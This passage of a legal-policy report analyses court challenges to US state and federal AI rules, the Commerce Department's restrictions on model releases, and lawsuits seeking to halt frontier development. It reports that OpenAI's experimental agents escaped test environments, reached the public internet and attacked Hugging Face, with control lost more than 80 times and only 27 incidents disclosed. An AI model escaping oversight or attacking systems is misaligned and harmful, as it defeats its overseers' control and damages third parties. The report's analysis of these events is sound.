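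xAI's other new argument concerned equal protection. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state that treats people differently by race must satisfy strict scrutiny, and one that does so by sex must meet a somewhat lower standard. Colorado's law exempted AI tools that businesses use to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Two weeks after xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the case against Colorado. It argued that the exemption allowed discrimination for some people and not others, and that the law made companies take account of race, sex and religion, as LexisNexis (2026) reports.

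No judge ruled on any of these arguments. The parties jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and it agreed. According to HR Dive, xAI would have 28 days to ask for an injunction or amend its complaint after Colorado adopted either a new law or rules to carry out the old one. The legislature then replaced SB 24-205 with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. While the replacement awaited the governor's signature, Wharton described it as narrower and based more on transparency and disclosure.

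The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, counts the pause as the Justice Department's first win against a state AI law. That overstates the result, because Colorado agreed to the pause and the court did not assess the government's case. The suit's effect on the legislature is also hard to isolate. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, legislators had already delayed the law once, and a working group he convened helped draft the revision. The suit probably made legislators hurry, and it gave opponents of the old law a good reason to refuse another delay, but Colorado might well have weakened the law without it.

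Still, Colorado replaced one of the most ambitious state AI laws in the country before its duties began, about five weeks after a company sued and without any judgment. A count of court rulings would not include this. The case fits none of the five outcomes in the first section, and on the strict count the legislature gets the credit because legislators wrote both versions. The change also shifts Colorado's legal risk, because a law based on disclosure gives challengers less room to argue equal protection and more room to argue compelled speech, the question now before the Ninth Circuit.

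### What a president's order can do to a state law

The Justice Department's intervention followed an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and gave tasks to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the FTC.

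The order could not cancel a state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not to a president's instructions to his own officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush did not bind Texas. The memorandum told state courts to reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican citizens, so that the United States would comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Court reasoned that neither a treaty nor Congress had given the president the power to override Texas law.

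Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law with regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves how far those powers extend. An FCC disclosure standard for AI would therefore have to rest on a communications statute that Congress wrote for telephones and broadcasters, and the states would contest it.

The Task Force can sue a state in the name of the United States, join a private company's suit, or file a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making it a party. The department joined xAI's suit in Colorado. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed only a statement of interest in Minnesota, in August. These two are its only known filings against state AI laws in the year since the order. The Civil Rights Act of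 1964 lets the Attorney General join equal protection cases about race, religion or sex that he or she certifies are of general public importance. That may explain why the department challenged Colorado's law on equality grounds and left the free speech claims to xAI.

The rest of the order had fallen behind schedule by June. The Washington Legal Foundation reported that the Commerce Department had not released its evaluation of state laws, which held up the FCC, and that the FTC was more than two months late with a policy statement. In July, a federal proposal singled out Colorado's law even though the state had already repealed it, as reported by Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. (The Justice Department formed another AI group in November to coordinate its own enforcement against misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department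 creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Despite the similar name, it has a different job.)

### Election deepfakes

States have done worst in court when they have banned AI-generated political content. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a fake campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. California's governor said such videos should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly spreading deceptive AI-generated content about candidates around elections. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

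Kohls sued the same day. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within about two weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted political speech based on its content, and he found that California had less restrictive options, such as answering false claims with true ones or relying on narrower laws against defamation and fraud. That same month, he held that Section 230 preempted AB 2655. Montana has also lost a case over its election deepfake law.

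Minnesota's 2023 law against election deepfakes is still in force. Kohls also challenged this law, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld a trial judge's refusal to block it. Franson had standing to sue, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). But she had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, and Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judges thought this undercut her claim to urgency. They did not need to decide whether the law was constitutional. Political deepfakes that are allowed in California could therefore still be illegal in Minnesota, and so far the main legal reason for the difference is that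 Kohls sued California immediately.

### Minnesota's nudification ban

Delay was also the main issue when xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" tools. Only one of the state's 198 legislators voted against the ban, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026. It prohibits companies from letting users make a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original picture. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

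xAI accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping fake nude images of people who have not consented. It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much. The state's reply is in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It contends that the law regulates a tool, and that supplying the tool is no more expressive than selling lock picks to someone who wants to break into a bookshop. If anybody is speaking, it is the users. And xAI is badly placed to defend their rights, since it forbids them to make such images and has sued some who did.

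The comparison with lock picks is probably not the state's best argument, because the law identifies a forbidden tool by the picture it produces, which makes it hard to say that content is irrelevant. The state's stronger argument is that xAI has brought a facial challenge. Much of what the law covers, including child sexual abuse material and obscenity, has no constitutional protection, and xAI would have to show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the constitutional ones. It could point to the statute's definition of "nudify", which does not mention consent and so might cover a picture that an adult makes of himself.

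Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September without deciding any of these issues. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. He wrote that if the company had truly feared irreparable harm, it "would have acted more quickly", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The state had compared xAI with opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, who had all sued by 3 June and got a ruling before 1 August, even though Walz signed that ban nearly three weeks after the nudification ban. Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026) reports that Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.

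On 2 October the Eighth Circuit blocked the law until it decides the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The judges may doubt that the law is constitutional, or they may only have thought Frank too strict about the delay. xAI had waited 81 days, much less than Franson's 16 months, and unlike her it sued before the law took effect. The Eighth Circuit's order may not help other companies. xAI had asked the trial court to protect only itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order*.

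By then the Minnesota law had applied to xAI for two months. According to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, the law changed Grok before any court had considered whether it was valid.

### The tally in early December 2026

| Law | Latest result | Can the state enforce it against the challenger? |
|---|---|---|
| California, training data (AB 2013) | Injunction refused; appeal argued | Yes |
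| Minnesota, election deepfakes | Injunction refused because of delay; upheld on appeal | Yes |
| Minnesota, nudification tools | Blocked during the appeal, without reasons | No |
| California, election deepfakes (AB 2839) | Struck down under the First Amendment | No |
| California, platforms' duties on deepfakes (AB 2655) | Struck down as preempted by Section 230 | No |
| Montana, election deepfakes | Challenger won | No |
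| Colorado, algorithmic discrimination (SB 24-205) | Enforcement paused by agreement; legislature replaced the law | No |

States can enforce only two of these seven laws against their challengers, but the list is a poor sample of state AI laws. xAI or Kohls was involved in six of the seven disputes, and both chose laws they thought they could beat. Four of the seven laws are about political speech, which American courts protect most strongly. The only pure disclosure law on the list has survived so far, and a company planning for future AI rules should give that case more weight than the deepfake rulings.

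### The frontier-model laws

The state laws that deal most directly with advanced AI have drawn the fewest lawsuits. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, disclose how they assess and reduce their models' risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois also has a frontier-model law. No developer appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

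One likely reason is that the laws require little that the leading developers were not already doing. Several had published safety frameworks before SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A company that sued would spend money and lose some of its good reputation to avoid publishing a document that it mostly has already. This could change if a state began to punish companies for what their frameworks say, or if a smaller developer that publishes nothing became subject to the law.

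A challenger's best argument would be that the law compels speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children and what they were doing about them. It applied strict scrutiny because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the law required companies to "opine on" those risks, not just state facts. A safety framework for a frontier model is similar to such a report. Courts have also held that warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, were too controversial to qualify for the more lenient *Zauderer* test because scientists disagreed about whether they cause cancer. The same reasoning could apply to disclosures about catastrophic AI risk, since experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

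A recent dispute over climate reporting supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked, while an appeal was pending, a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks, but let a companion law on reporting corporate emissions go ahead, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). Emissions can be measured, whereas reporting risks requires judgement. By that standard, AB 2013's list of datasets is safer from legal challenge than SB 53's safety frameworks.

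California would answer that SB 53 lets developers describe their methods in their own words, without endorsing the state's view of how dangerous AI is. Business customers have a practical reason to want that information when deciding whether to build on a model, which supports treating it as commercial speech. The duty to report incidents is even easier to defend, because developers report facts to officials instead of the public. A court could strike down the publishing duties and leave the reporting duty in place.

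The other arguments against the frontier laws are weaker. A developer can publish one framework for the whole country, so the burden on interstate commerce is small, and *Ross* makes it harder to object that the law affects companies elsewhere. The commerce argument would be stronger if a state told developers how to train their models, or if two states imposed duties that no single model could satisfy. A company can sometimes adapt a product state by state, but it cannot do the same with training. Minnesota's brief, for example, cites a declaration in which xAI says it can switch off its image-editing feature selectively. Challengers cannot yet rely on preemption, because Congress has considered bills that would preempt state laws but has not passed one. The Justice Department could not easily reuse its Colorado argument either, since a duty to publish safety plans does not classify anyone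 by race or sex.

Any suit over SB 53 will depend heavily on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about AB 2013, the training-data law. If the judges apply *Zauderer* to AB 2013, California can defend much of SB 53 as factual disclosure about a product. If they hold that even a list of datasets is not commercial speech, strict scrutiny will apply, and SB 53's safety frameworks will be the obvious next requirement to challenge.

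## Can courts set or remove limits on advanced AI when Congress has not acted?

California's SB 53 makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks, but it does not let the state keep a model off the market. In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market for nineteen days without a new statute. Five months later, four nonprofit groups asked a California judge to stop five companies from developing new frontier models. If Congress does not act, courts could therefore remove limits the president imposes, or impose their own.

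### The voluntary framework and the secret letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

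Early readers disagreed about how much this mattered. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described an administration that felt it had to do something, "no matter how timid". In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order could form the basis of a workable system but should have been mandatory. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

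Heath's reading has held up best. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter told Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and they returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

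OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, and explained that the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch about twelve days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a persistent critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, had reached the same conclusion in June.

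"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July. Events since then are harder to describe because the government finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four federal bodies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wants the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to get the records quickly. Winning would not change the rules for any model, but it is hard to argue that officials have exceeded their powers without knowing what they require and which statute they rely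 on.

### Did Commerce have the power?

The simplest objection to the June letter is that Congress never gave the Commerce Department this power. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, but the Harvard Law Review essay finds that they fit the letter poorly. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. The letter applied to nearly all foreigners and did not specify the military-intelligence use at issue.

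It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, without ever seeing the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which largely determine its behaviour). The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

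The government could answer that access alone lets a rival copy a model through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as an export of this kind. The challenger has the stronger argument on the text of the regulations alone.

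A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under a vaguely worded part of the Clean Air Act. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

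Whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security is unsettled. In February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that an emergency-powers statute did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, and the dissenters thought it had no place in a case about foreign affairs. Vladeck, in *212. The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*, finds the dissenters inconsistent, because they had used the doctrine against President Biden's student-loan relief, which rested on a statute with just as strong a link to national security. An analysis of the ruling in Lawfare lists civilian export controls among the powers that Justice Gorsuch's reasoning could reach next. Gorsuch asks whether the president would have any constitutional authority over the subject without the statute. The president would probably have little over a commercial chatbot, since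 the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, but would have more over military secrets.

Anthropic could also argue that it was denied due process. The government usually has to give notice, reasons and a chance to respond before it takes away something to which a person has a legal claim. Anthropic received a secret letter without warning. It would still have to show that it had a legal claim to keep offering the models, which would be difficult, though this is easier for a product already on sale than for one still awaiting approval.

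### What the encryption cases decided

The free-speech argument has a precedent. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in February 1995, and the trial judge held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, is speech.

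In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. Courts allow such systems only with strong safeguards, but this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials had told him he could export a chapter of his textbook in print without a licence but needed one for the programs in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech. It added that judges should consider what a program does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether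 the licensing rules were valid.

AI companies could quote both cases, but neither binds a court on the central question. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules so that most people needed only to notify officials to publish encryption source code. Software companies had lobbied for the change for years, and many members of Congress supported them. The litigation added to the pressure, but the executive branch ended the dispute by changing its rules, nearly five years after Bernstein sued.

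### Could Congress license frontier models?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) ask how American courts would treat a law requiring companies to get government approval before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it. Both work for organisations worried about dangerous AI and are sympathetic to licensing, which makes their list of legal obstacles more credible.

Mark and Scher first ask whether the First Amendment covers models at all. They think training algorithms probably count as speech because programmers write, discuss and teach them, like Bernstein's source code. They think weights probably do not count, because weights are trillions of numbers that nobody reads and so are closer to object code. They expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model, partly because the First Amendment also protects listeners. This distinction between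 weights and output would help a government defend restrictions on weights, but it would help much less with the June letter, which stopped people from getting answers.

If models do count as speech, a licensing system is a prior restraint and needs four safeguards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway. This is how the present system measures up:

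| Safeguard | The federal system in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval | The government has not published any |
| A prompt decision | GPT-5.6 waited about twelve days, with no known deadline |
| Review by a court | Congress has closed the usual route for export controls |
| The government must justify a refusal | The June letter left it to Anthropic to seek a licence |

Next, a court would ask whether the licence depends on what a model says. A test of whether a model explains how to make a bioweapon judges the model's text, so a judge may well call it a content-based rule and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think a narrow test could survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were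 about to attack the United States. A court might likewise accept a serious future danger from AI as a good enough reason for the test.

Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend. To stop a publication in advance, the government must show that the publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not met that burden. In 1979 a trial judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

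Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. Since then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents have attacked another company's servers. The attack gives the government better evidence for licensing, but it caused far less damage than would be needed to justify censoring a research paper.

Mark and Scher's firmest conclusion is that Congress must act first. No existing agency has the power to license frontier models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, which they think is a poor basis for restricting a product. Nobody tested that use of the act in court before Trump revoked the order. Even with a new statute, ordinary procedure would be slow. White House officials may take 90 days to review a draft rule, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review may take another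 90. That comes to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Congress could waive most of these steps, and Mark and Scher want it to waive the White House review.

### Why so few challenges reach judgment

No court has ruled on the objections to the June letter, although they are good ones. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not a release, and that Fable and its answers are informational material that the government may not control. The models became available again eight days later. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed restriction has ended, unless the government seems likely to repeat it.

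Congress has also made export controls unusually hard to challenge. People who think a federal agency has broken the law normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act bars such suits. A challenger has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. Showing that they reasoned badly or ignored the evidence is not enough.

National security also makes judges cautious. In *The Supreme Court & the Unaccountable Racialized Security State*, Sinnar (2025) describes how the Supreme Court restrained the president for a few years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then regularly told judges to defer when the government invoked national security. The tariff ruling shows that this deference has limits, but it can still be extensive, at least when Congress has passed a law, as in the TikTok case.

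Developers are also reluctant to sue. Anthropic obeyed the letter and appears not to have challenged it in court. A developer needs the government's goodwill for its next release and perhaps for large contracts. A lawsuit to win back a model might take years, and the model will be obsolete in months. Delay here favours the government, because a short ban can end before any judge examines it, although Wilf-Townsend argues that delay favours AI companies.

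### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Anthropic did sue over a different measure, its designation as a supply chain risk. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The talks failed, and in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

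The government used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco quickly blocked one designation with a preliminary injunction, then held it unlawful in August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the measure "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the Pentagon's views on the use of AI.

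On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work. Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

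The two results can be reconciled because the courts considered different questions. The San Francisco judge examined the government's motive, which officials had stated openly. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had a reasonable basis for distrusting a supplier, a question on which judges defer heavily to the military. Neither court decided what Anthropic may build or sell to everyone else. The case suggests that courts will let the executive choose its own suppliers but will stop it from openly punishing a developer for its opinions. A security-based limit on release would fall somewhere between those two actions.

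### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want a court order stopping the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

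California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other laws, and the groups rely on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms the health or property of a whole community. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they point to models that escaped test environments and attacked government websites. They also quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The groups argue in their complaint that no other industry may treat its unsafe products "as inevitable".

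That last argument has force, because a drug company that said its next product might kill everybody would not be allowed to sell it. But a statute requires drug companies to get approval before selling a product. No such statute exists for AI, and the nonprofits are asking a judge to impose the requirement without one.

The case has several weak points that a judge would reach before that problem. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits answer that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of advancing AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement. Federal courts have become stricter about such claims, which is one reason to sue in a state court.

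Causation is harder to prove. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, but that does not show that Meta's next model will harm anybody. Most of the harm the groups fear has not happened yet, and experts disagree about how likely it is. California judges may also decline to grant relief under this law if it would draw them into complex economic policy, as an order to stop developing frontier AI clearly would. The companies would raise a First Amendment defense too.

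A judge who overcame these obstacles would still have to write an order that settled whether an update to an existing model, or a smaller, cheaper version, counts as a new one, and who decides when development is safe enough to resume. The nonprofits' chance of getting a lasting freeze is probably below 2 percent. They may have more success obtaining internal documents, if the case survives long enough, and pressuring legislators.

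### California's narrower case

Four days later, California sued OpenAI in the same court under the same two bodies of law. Its case is much stronger because it concerns one company and something that has already happened.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how OpenAI's experimental agents got onto the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models while testing them, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that about 700 agents took part and that they reached five customer datasets. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents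 during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. A judge can decide this ordinary consumer-protection claim without a theory of catastrophic risk, and the attorney general does not have to show that the state lost money. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

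The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, restitution, the surrender of profits, and orders to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. It would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both entities, but $5 billion if each misled customer counted and there were a million of them.

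The orders could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments, monitor its agents and report incidents, which would place real limits on frontier development, but only at OpenAI. In the New Mexico case against Meta, the judge mostly adopted measures the company had proposed, and a similar order is the most likely good outcome for California. OpenAI says it has already begun to tighten its controls, which could also help the two sides reach a settlement.

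Other states are asking courts for more. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that the request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request may not have caused the pause, because the company had plenty of other reasons to pause after the summer. In October, eight more states sued over conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

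### Can competitors agree to slow down?

A court could also rule that a voluntary slowdown is illegal. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers filed a class action in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and that slower improvement makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

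The subscribers' main problem is proving that an agreement exists. Four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and courts dismiss antitrust claims based only on similar behaviour. The subscribers would also have to show that the agreement made products worse or slowed their improvement.

If AI companies made a binding deal, its good purpose might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that it is dangerous. AI companies would have to find a way around that precedent.

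Amodei saw the risk and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate such talks or at least enable them. The plaintiffs do not object to a single company slowing down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Even a weak suit can therefore discourage private coordination and push the companies towards the government. A statute could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but a supportive letter from an official would give much less protection against private plaintiffs.

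### Injuries from chatbots

Courts have made the most progress on ordinary injury claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an October 2024 suit over a teenager's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the words were speech. She also allowed product-liability claims over the app's design, so a jury could have judged that design somewhat as it would judge a car's.

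The case ended in a settlement, so no appeals court reviewed either point. Other families have also sued, including the parents of a 16-year-old, who brought a case against OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's conversations with their son before his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. California had passed a law on companion chatbots by November, when Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The companies and the legislature changed the rules for teenagers before any appeals court had explained what a chatbot developer owes its users.

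Both injury suits and licensing become harder if a model's answers are protected speech, and easier if they are not. A developer that defeats an injury claim on free-speech grounds would also gain an argument against the Commerce Department.

### Rules made one case at a time

There is a good argument for letting courts go first. Legislators in 2024 could not have written a sensible rule about 700 agents attacking another company, because nobody knew what such an attack would look like. A judge sees the logs and emails, hears witnesses under oath, and can design an order for the failure that occurred. Legal investigations also uncover facts, as California's did with the 80 incidents. The prospect of paying damages gives every developer some reason to be careful before anyone sues.

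But an order against OpenAI does not bind Anthropic or Google, let alone a Chinese laboratory. Judges in nine states could give OpenAI nine different sets of instructions for training the same model. Courts also award damages only after the harm has happened. Damages work fairly well for injuries that money can partly repair and that recur often enough for developers to learn from them, but they would do nothing about a single irreversible disaster, which the November plaintiffs fear most.

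Courts can use nuisance law to act before harm occurs, but the process has been slow. California cities and counties sued paint companies in 2000 over lead in old houses. They won an order for $1.15 billion at trial, an appeals court reduced it in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The case took nineteen years even though the science of lead poisoning was well established. Frontier AI will change many times over in a period that long, and a judge would have to rely on experts who disagree about the basic danger.

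The federal government may also take the defendants' side. The Justice Department opposed the NAACP, a civil-rights group, in its suit over gas turbines that power an xAI data centre in Mississippi, partly because the military uses xAI's Grok. Vladeck calls the filing remarkable. If the department argues that an air-pollution case threatens national security, it would surely make the same argument about an order to stop training frontier models.

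### The executive as rule-maker

Based on the evidence from 2026, the president and his officials are more likely than judges to decide when an American frontier model reaches the public, at least until Congress acts. The Commerce Department removed two models with one letter, and OpenAI held back a third at the government's request. No court appears to have stopped a developer from training or releasing a frontier model, or to have overturned a federal restriction on one. This record best fits the forecast in the first section in which governments settle the limits through orders and decisions aimed at individual companies.

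But the executive's control is narrower than that record suggests. The administration has used it to address cybersecurity and military risks, but has shown little interest in limiting chatbots that harm teenagers and has joined lawsuits against states that regulate AI. State attorneys general and injury lawyers are acting instead, mostly through settlements.

The unpublished framework is also fragile. A president can drop it as easily as he adopted it, and a developer that refused to cooperate could expose how little law supports it. Democrats won control of Congress in November, ABC News reports, and many of them want to regulate AI, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. If Commerce sends another letter like the one in June and leaves it in force for several months, a court will probably rule on whether access to a model is an export. If the government lost that ruling, it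 would lose its fastest tool and would then need Congress to act or developers to keep consenting.

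## How will European courts shape the AI Act?

The EU already has the kind of statute that the US Congress has not passed. Its AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It also regulates general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, whatever people use them for. No EU court appears to have ruled yet on whether any part of the Act is valid.

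### The dates, and who changed them

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages.

| Rule | Original application date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
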